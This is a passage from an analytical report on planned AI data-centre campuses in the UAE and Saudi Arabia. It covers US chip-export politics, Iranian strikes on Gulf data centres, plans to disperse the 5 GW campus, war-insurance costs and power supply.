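| 0.5 | $37 billion | 1.2 GW | $225 billion | 4.1 |
| 1 | $27.5 billion | 0.9 GW | $300 billion | 5.5 |
| 2 | $18 billion | 0.6 GW | $450 billion | 8.2 |

With one-to-one matching, a single $310 billion Gulf campus, equal to 1% of US GDP, would require $620 billion. Spread over five years, that would still be $124 billion a year, more than twice Abu Dhabi's ordinary capacity.

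The cost of matching depends on which investments count towards the match and which spending must be matched. The UAE has separately pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, more than nine times the low price of the 5 GW campus. If money under that pledge also counts towards the match, the UAE could meet its promise without investing anything extra. The match may also apply only to Emirati companies' own spending. If they paid for the buildings and American tenants bought the chips, the Emirati share of 5 GW would be $50 billion to $60 billion. Matching would double that to $100 billion to $120 billion, still less than the price of the whole campus without a match.

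Matching also differs from a tax because the American half of the investment buys assets that should earn a return. That half could pay for a data centre that the same developer uses. A developer that can link distant sites might get as much computing power from two half-size campuses as from one large one, but the Gulf campus would be smaller.

Humain has its own plans in the US, including data centres with the American company Global AI, according to Amwal. The November approval statement does not require Saudi Arabia to match its spending at home.

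### Who decides what runs on the machines

OpenAI would be the main tenant deciding what runs on the machines at Stargate UAE, within the limits of its lease and US law. Reuters reported that Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said the finished cluster would have enough capacity to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced models. Machines serving those local users would not be available for training runs.

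The US approvals do not reserve a share of capacity for American companies, G42 or Humain. The clearest split any of the companies has disclosed is for Humain's planned 84 MW of Nvidia equipment, 60% of which would go to an unnamed American client. That is too little capacity to show what Humain would do with several gigawatts at Al-Saad.

When one tenant rents most of a campus, the tenant's income and plans determine how large the campus can become. Under Epoch AI's model, the owner of a 5 GW campus would need about $43 billion a year to cover its costs. Renting all of the planned Abu Dhabi campus would therefore take 85% of the roughly $50 billion OpenAI has committed to computing for 2026. To rent the whole site while keeping no more than a fifth of its computing in the UAE, OpenAI would need a computing budget of more than $210 billion a year. Renting one gigawatt is far easier to justify,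 since it would take about a sixth of OpenAI's 2026 spending.

A fund that finances such a site, as landlord or lender, could try to attract a larger tenant by charging less. Offering 5 GW at half the full cost would forgo about $21 billion a year, nearly two-fifths of Abu Dhabi's ordinary capacity. But the tenant might use the discounted machines to serve customers rather than for an unusually large training run. A lease could require such a run, though a developer with sites in the United States would have little reason to accept that condition.

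A Gulf company could instead train the model itself. Humain already has a language model, ALLaM, which underlies a chat system for the world's 400 million or more Arabic speakers, but that market alone is unlikely to justify a training run on several gigawatts. G42 has more freedom because until April 2027 it can import as many chips as suppliers will sell it. However, it has almost nowhere to put them, because OpenAI and Oracle are supposed to operate the first 200 MW at the Abu Dhabi campus.

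### The debate in Washington

Supporters of chip exports think countries unable to buy American technology will turn to China. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026), a Middle East Institute memo, argues that clear security standards give emerging markets a reason to choose American systems over Chinese ones. Amos Hochstein, a former US energy envoy, told a Semafor conference that the United States had "never been able to restrict technology" and should court countries that might otherwise move towards China. He said he would rather work with the UAE than with Spain, which he accused of putting equipment from China's Huawei in its intelligence systems.

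The strength of this argument depends on whether China can export comparable chips in large numbers. If it can't, a Gulf state without American chips would have to build less. The argument is stronger in the long run, since a country that builds its data centres and software around one supplier is slow to switch.

Critics object for different reasons. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative research organisation, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the UAE had been a great partner in the war but had not necessarily shown that it could keep a data centre secure. Others object to building so much advanced computing outside the United States, even for American tenants such as OpenAI.

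Democrats in Congress also suspect corruption. In January 2025, four days before Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had recently started. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited both that stake and the risk that technology would reach China when she objected to the July rule, according to Freifeld. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said the arrangement could be "an illegal pay-to-play scheme". The White House has denied any conflict of interest. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official who oversees export controls, told a House committee that he had not discussed the chips with the Trump family or World Liberty's executives. He called the agreement one of the administration's most significant achievements.

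None of these people says how many gigawatts Washington would accept, but their arguments imply different limits. If Soliman and Hochstein are right, the United States has no reason to stop at 1 GW as long as the chips are American and China cannot use them. It might allow all 5 GW if the UAE could pay and find tenants. Sobolik's concern suggests approving chips in stages as the operator proves its security, much as the department did in November 2025, when it approved enough for 70 to 100 MW. Those who want to keep the most advanced computing in the United States would presumably hold any Gulf site well below the size of the largest American ones, even with an American operator.

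The supporters had the advantage in 2026. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the July rule left no room for further debate within the administration. That is probably too strong, since officials must decide on G42 again by April 2027. BIS also issued the rule without a public comment period, so a later administration could reverse it just as quickly. The UAE's status invites a challenge because it is the only country in its group outside the international export control agreements.

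In November, BIS imposed new chip licence requirements on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it thought chips might be diverted from there, according to National Law Review. Companies headquartered in the United States can still receive chips in those countries if they file monthly reports. If BIS treated the UAE the same way, an American tenant would keep its access to chips, but an Emirati owner might lose it.

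A 5 GW campus would be exposed to changes in US chip licensing for a long time. If builders started the later phases in 2027 and took five years, they would still be installing chips well after the next president takes office in January 2029. An owner who replaced the chips every four years would need American consent again for each new set.

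## War damage, dispersal and electricity supply

Data centres in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh are within range of Iranian missiles and drones. In 2026 Iran put Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain out of service and named Stargate UAE as a target. Construction has continued, but Emirati officials are considering splitting the 5 GW campus into several smaller sites. The UAE could then spend at least as much on data centres as before without building a site as large as the one it announced.

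### Strikes and threats since February 2026

The war began in February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and the Gulf states that host American forces. In early March its drones hit two AWS data centres in the UAE, and another drone landed near a third data centre, in Bahrain, and damaged it. AWS reported structural damage, loss of power and, in places, water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune (2026).

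A second group of AWS data centres in Bahrain failed in April, taking the company's whole Bahrain operation offline. By September AWS had run out of ways to restore it. AWS also could not restore access to one of its three zones in the UAE, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, reported that most customers in Bahrain had moved their work abroad in time, but some data was permanently lost. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* describes a later cruise missile strike on the Bahrain site, which Iranian state media claimed was "destroyed".

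Iran threatened the Abu Dhabi project soon after the first strikes. In late March its Revolutionary Guard published a list of 18 companies it might attack, including G42, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). In April the Iranian armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE and mapped its supposed location. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed the location to Reuters. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had already targeted.

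A 14-point deal on 17 June did not end the fighting, and in October the two sides were still exchanging occasional strikes, though less intensely than in March and April. The Houthis, a Yemeni movement aligned with Iran, greatly increased their attacks on Saudi Arabia. EnterpriseAM reports that these attacks caused many casualties and forced the kingdom to postpone its main investment conference. The known damage to data centres has been in the UAE and Bahrain, but Humain's sites face a similar danger.

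Some of the newer threats are aimed at investors. In October Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of Iran's parliament, warned governments, funds and companies in the region not to give finance, land or energy to AI companies that helped Iran's enemies. Mohsen Rezaei, who heads Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said the same month that a new war could extend to undersea cables, data centres and AI facilities, according to Ajker Patrika's *Iran Threatens Gulf Oil, Data and AI Infrastructure*. Cook (2026), in *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*, reported on 30 November that Rezaei had repeated the threat in a CNN interview and said attacks on American-linked data centres could cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century".

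According to Știrile ProTV's *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf*, about half a dozen analysts told CNN that this was an exaggeration and that they expected sustained attacks to seriously harm Gulf economies but do little harm to the American one. Gulf News' *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* cites a forecast by the International Energy Agency (IEA) that the United States will have around half of the global data-centre market by 2030. An American developer that lost its Gulf machines could therefore keep operating elsewhere, while the host would be left with damaged buildings and no rent.

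### Construction and tenants during the war

Khazna kept building in Abu Dhabi through the war, Greg Jasmin told Khaleej Times in August, although managers had to work out how crews could continue safely and customers kept asking whether the company was still committed to the project. He said all the company's existing data centres had kept operating. Unnamed people familiar with the work gave a similar account to the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية (*مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب*, 2026) and said the builders had taken measures to protect workers at the height of the war. Humain also says it is on schedule.

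Tahir Gok, a consultant on data centres in the region, told EnterpriseAM that there had been no broad stoppages on more than $100 billion of Gulf AI projects, though the closure of the Strait of Hormuz and the worldwide shortage of equipment had caused some delays. But most of these projects have little construction under way to stop. MEED's *Gulf data centre ambitions face delivery test* (2026) described the region's planned data centres in October as "still almost entirely at the design stage". Work on Stargate UAE's first two buildings is therefore weak evidence that the later phases will start.

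The tenants may be less committed than the builders. In September Tom's Hardware, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had still not signed a lease for the 1 GW it was expected to take. A month earlier, Jasmin had said that customers had leased all the capacity Khazna was building. Both statements could be true if another company, such as G42's cloud division, has leased the first buildings and plans to rent computing power to OpenAI. In that case an Emirati company would bear the loss if OpenAI decided not to rent it.

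Other foreign companies are making modest promises. Microsoft said in September that it would invest more than $10 billion in Gulf technology by 2030, but only $2 billion of that was new. Amazon plans to have up to 50 MW available in its Saudi AI Zone by 2028, a twentieth of the gigawatt it has said the zone could reach. Gok has heard from several international developers that their boards have become more cautious about further investment in the Middle East. He thinks the war is only part of the reason, since developers also don't yet know whether Gulf sites can attract enough customers.

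### The plan to spread the campus across the UAE

Emirati officials began reviewing their plans soon after the first attacks, according to six people who spoke to Reuters for its September report, including an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. Four of the six said the 5 GW project would now probably be a network of data centres across the country. Two people expected the first gigawatt to stay where it is, with extra protection against air attack.

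Officials are also considering putting some buildings underground. Facilities for the most sensitive data, such as the military's, might go inside mountains. Most of the UAE is flat desert, so these would have to be in the northern or north-eastern emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah. Three of the sources said the new design would include interceptors for drones and missiles, and equipment to jam their electronics. Another mentioned blast-resistant concrete and additional backup power and cooling.

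The sources were all anonymous, and Reuters could not determine how close the authorities were to a final plan or how much the changes would affect costs and dates. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that the details were "subject to continuous review" for security and resilience. This neither confirms nor denies the report, because G42 could build the first phase on schedule while redesigning the rest. OpenAI said only that it was making good progress with the UAE.

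The report is plausible because other Emirati builders are also considering building underground. Warner (2026), in *UAE infrastructure moves underground*, says the new airport planned for Dubai may have underground sections.

### What dispersal does to spending at one site

Dispersal could sharply reduce the money invested at any one site even if national spending stayed the same. The table uses $30 billion per gigawatt and the earlier method of charging a 100-day run for its share of a four-year hardware life. The last row assumes that protection makes the buildings and their equipment 50% more expensive, an illustrative figure because nobody has published an estimate.

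| Layout of the 5 GW | Total cost | Cost of the largest site | 100-day run using the whole of that site |
|---|---|---|---|
| One campus | $150 billion | $150 billion | $10.3 billion |
| One site of 1 GW and two of 2 GW | $150 billion | $60 billion | $4.1 billion |
| Five sites of 1 GW | $150 billion | $30 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Five sites of 1 GW with costlier buildings | $175–180 billion | $35–36 billion | $2.4–2.5 billion |

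In the last row, the UAE project costs up to a fifth more than the original campus would have, but its largest site costs less than a quarter as much as that campus.

A developer could still link the dispersed sites and use all 5 GW for one training run, which would again cost at least $10.3 billion and count in full towards Cotra's ceiling. But large runs work best when the chips are close together, as Andrea Zanon points out in The National, and splitting them up can reduce performance.

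Dispersal protects a training run less well than it protects ordinary cloud services. A company can move a website or a payment system to another data centre when one fails. If a single run depends on five sites, the loss of one could halt it until engineers rearrange the work on the remaining machines. The developer would still have its most recent saved copy of the model if it had stored one elsewhere, but it would have a fifth less computing power for the rest of the run.

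Separate sites do not guarantee safety, even for cloud services. AWS had designed its services in Bahrain to survive the loss of one group of data centres, but Iran damaged two. The UAE is much larger, but an attacker with enough drones could still hit several sites.

### Protection and insurance

Every additional site needs its own grid connection, cooling, backup power and defences. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the UAE government's head of cyber security, said protection must extend to substations, cable routes and undersea links, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026). There would be more of this infrastructure to guard with five sites than with one.

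Jamming equipment and nets are the cheapest protection against drones. Underground buildings and systems that shoot drones down cost much more. Owners can also store spare parts to repair damage quickly. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told EnterpriseAM that data centres were "soft targets", large and easy to find on a map, and that the cost of protecting them made building in the Gulf less attractive. He had opposed American AI data centres in the region before the war, but a developer choosing between Texas and Abu Dhabi would also have to consider that cost. Humain and G42 say they will strengthen their sites but give no details.

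Insurance prices are the best available measure of what the danger costs. Joe Peiser of the insurance broker Aon said in April that the annual price of a $100 million policy against war and terrorism damage in the region had risen from $250,000 before the war to $5 million, or from 0.25% of the insured value to 5% (Hoffman, 2026, *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*). An S&P analyst gave a higher figure of 6% to 8% of a property's value, compared with well under 1% in peacetime (Hindustan Times, *Insurance That Covered Terror, Not War, Leaves Companies Rushing for Cover*).

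At these rates, insuring a $30 billion, 1 GW site would cost $1.5 billion to $2.4 billion a year. This would add 18% to 28% to the $8.5 billion a year that Epoch AI estimates for owning and running a gigawatt. But that much cover was unavailable. Before the war, a developer could insure a single data centre for up to $3 billion. By April, Peiser thought he could arrange at most $100 million, little more than 1% of the estimated $7.6 billion cost of Stargate UAE's first 200 MW.

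These prices date from the first weeks of the war, when insurers knew least about their losses, and may have fallen since. EnterpriseAM still described a sharp increase in October but gave no figures. In July Aon offered up to $1 billion of terrorism cover for data centres worldwide, according to an announcement carried by AAP, but terrorism cover may not pay for war damage. The owners of the Fairmont the Palm, a Dubai hotel that caught fire early in the war, had insured it against terrorism and sabotage but not against war.

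Published evidence on lending costs is much weaker. Lenders usually want borrowers to insure the property that secures a loan, so the shortage of war cover probably makes private loans harder to get. State lenders can accept the risk for political reasons, and Humain's first outside financing came from a Saudi state body. If private lenders hold back, the governments will have to provide more of the money.

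A large sovereign wealth fund can also do without insurance. Losing a whole $30 billion site would cost Abu Dhabi's three main funds less than 2% of their assets. They could also promise to compensate American tenants for destroyed chips, which would cost nothing unless Iran attacked. But EnterpriseAM does not mention any such guarantee, and after an attack the funds would have to pay just when the government needed its savings for other repairs.

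### Electricity for one gigawatt and for five

A site that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.8 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours). The UAE used about 173 TWh in 2025, including about 3 TWh by data centres, according to Wood Mackenzie figures that Zanon cites in The National.

| Capacity at full load | Electricity used per year | Compared with UAE consumption in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First 200 MW | 1.8 TWh | 1% |
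| Stargate UAE, 1 GW | 8.8 TWh | 5% |
| Full campus, 5 GW | 44 TWh | 25% |

The full campus could need even more power if its 5 GW covers only the computing equipment. At the ratio of total power to computing power reported for the Stargate site in Texas, it would draw about 7.3 GW including cooling. If the machines ran constantly, it would use 64 TWh a year, or 37% of the country's 2025 electricity consumption.

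Even at 44 TWh, the campus would use about nine-tenths of what the four Barakah reactors could produce if they never stopped. Homes and businesses already use Barakah's electricity, so the campus would need new power stations. Stargate UAE alone would be much easier to supply because it would raise national consumption by only a twentieth.

Putting the whole 5 GW in one place would also make it harder for the grid to handle. The UAE's average demand is about 20 GW, so a fault that cut off the campus would instantly remove load equal to a quarter of that, and engineers would have to design the network to cope. Several smaller sites would reduce this risk, but each would need its own lines and substations, which might raise the total cost of connection.

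### New power stations and their cost

The UAE is building two large power projects that could help. Masdar, a state-owned renewable energy company, and the Emirates Water and Electricity Company (EWEC) have arranged financing for a $6.1 billion project with 5.2 GW of solar panels and 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries. It should deliver a constant 1 GW from 2027. L'imad's utility TAQA and EWEC are building a 1 GW gas-fired plant at Al Dhafra specifically to supply data centres. Its financing totals $980 million.

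The solar project needs panel capacity of more than five times its constant 1 GW output because the sun shines for only part of the day. Supplying 1 GW around the clock takes 24 GWh a day, which the panels would produce in about 4.6 hours at full output, plus a little longer to cover battery losses. Fully charged, the batteries hold 19 GWh and can supply 1 GW for 19 hours, enough for the night and some cloudy periods.

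Power plants cost much less than the data centres they supply. The table compares the costs of the two projects and Barakah with the campus's low-end price of $150 billion.

| Source of power | Capital cost per GW | Cost for 5 GW | Compared with the campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas plant at Al Dhafra | $1.0 billion | $4.9 billion | 3% |
| Barakah nuclear plant, 2016 estimate | $4.3 billion | $21 billion | 14% |
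| Solar panels and batteries | $6.1 billion | $31 billion | 20% |

The gas figure leaves out fuel and may not include all of the plant's construction cost. But it agrees with Berg and Ho's estimate of about $0.9 billion per gigawatt for new American gas plants. Even the solar option would add less to the cost of a gigawatt than the difference between the low and high estimates for the data centre itself.

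Electricity is therefore more likely to delay the campus than to make it unaffordable. The two projects would provide 2 GW, enough for Stargate UAE if the grid can carry the power to the site, but other customers will want some of the solar output. The remaining 4 GW of the campus would need several more plants, which nobody is likely to build without a firm plan for where the data centres will be. Zanon recommends that the UAE commit to a gigawatt of new generation for each additional gigawatt of data centres.

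### Whether the Gulf can add power faster than the United States

Zanon favors the UAE because state-backed companies there plan power stations, transmission lines and much of the demand together. An American developer has to queue to join a grid that other companies run. Projects waiting for a connection in the US total about 2,300 GW. That figure overstates the shortage because many of the projects will probably never go ahead, but a new AI campus can still wait years to connect.

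*The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, an analysis from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, identifies two other obstacles to building data centres in the United States. The country imported 71% of the large transformers it needed in 2023, and new White House restrictions on foreign grid equipment could make them harder to obtain. Local opposition is also growing, and 70% of Americans in a Gallup poll opposed an AI data centre in their area. Gulf governments face much less public resistance, which helps them build quickly.

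State control also limits how tenants can buy electricity. The UAE does not yet let companies buy it directly from a solar or wind farm, according to Wood Mackenzie. American cloud companies that have promised to use clean energy may find it easier to keep those promises in other countries.

American developers have so far been faster despite the queue. The New Carlisle site passed 1 GW of computing power in October 2026, while Stargate UAE had none in November. The UAE's planning system could matter more for the later phases, when a single site might need several new power stations at once. But if those phases are built as a network of smaller sites, the UAE will have less use for its ability to deliver 5 GW to one place.
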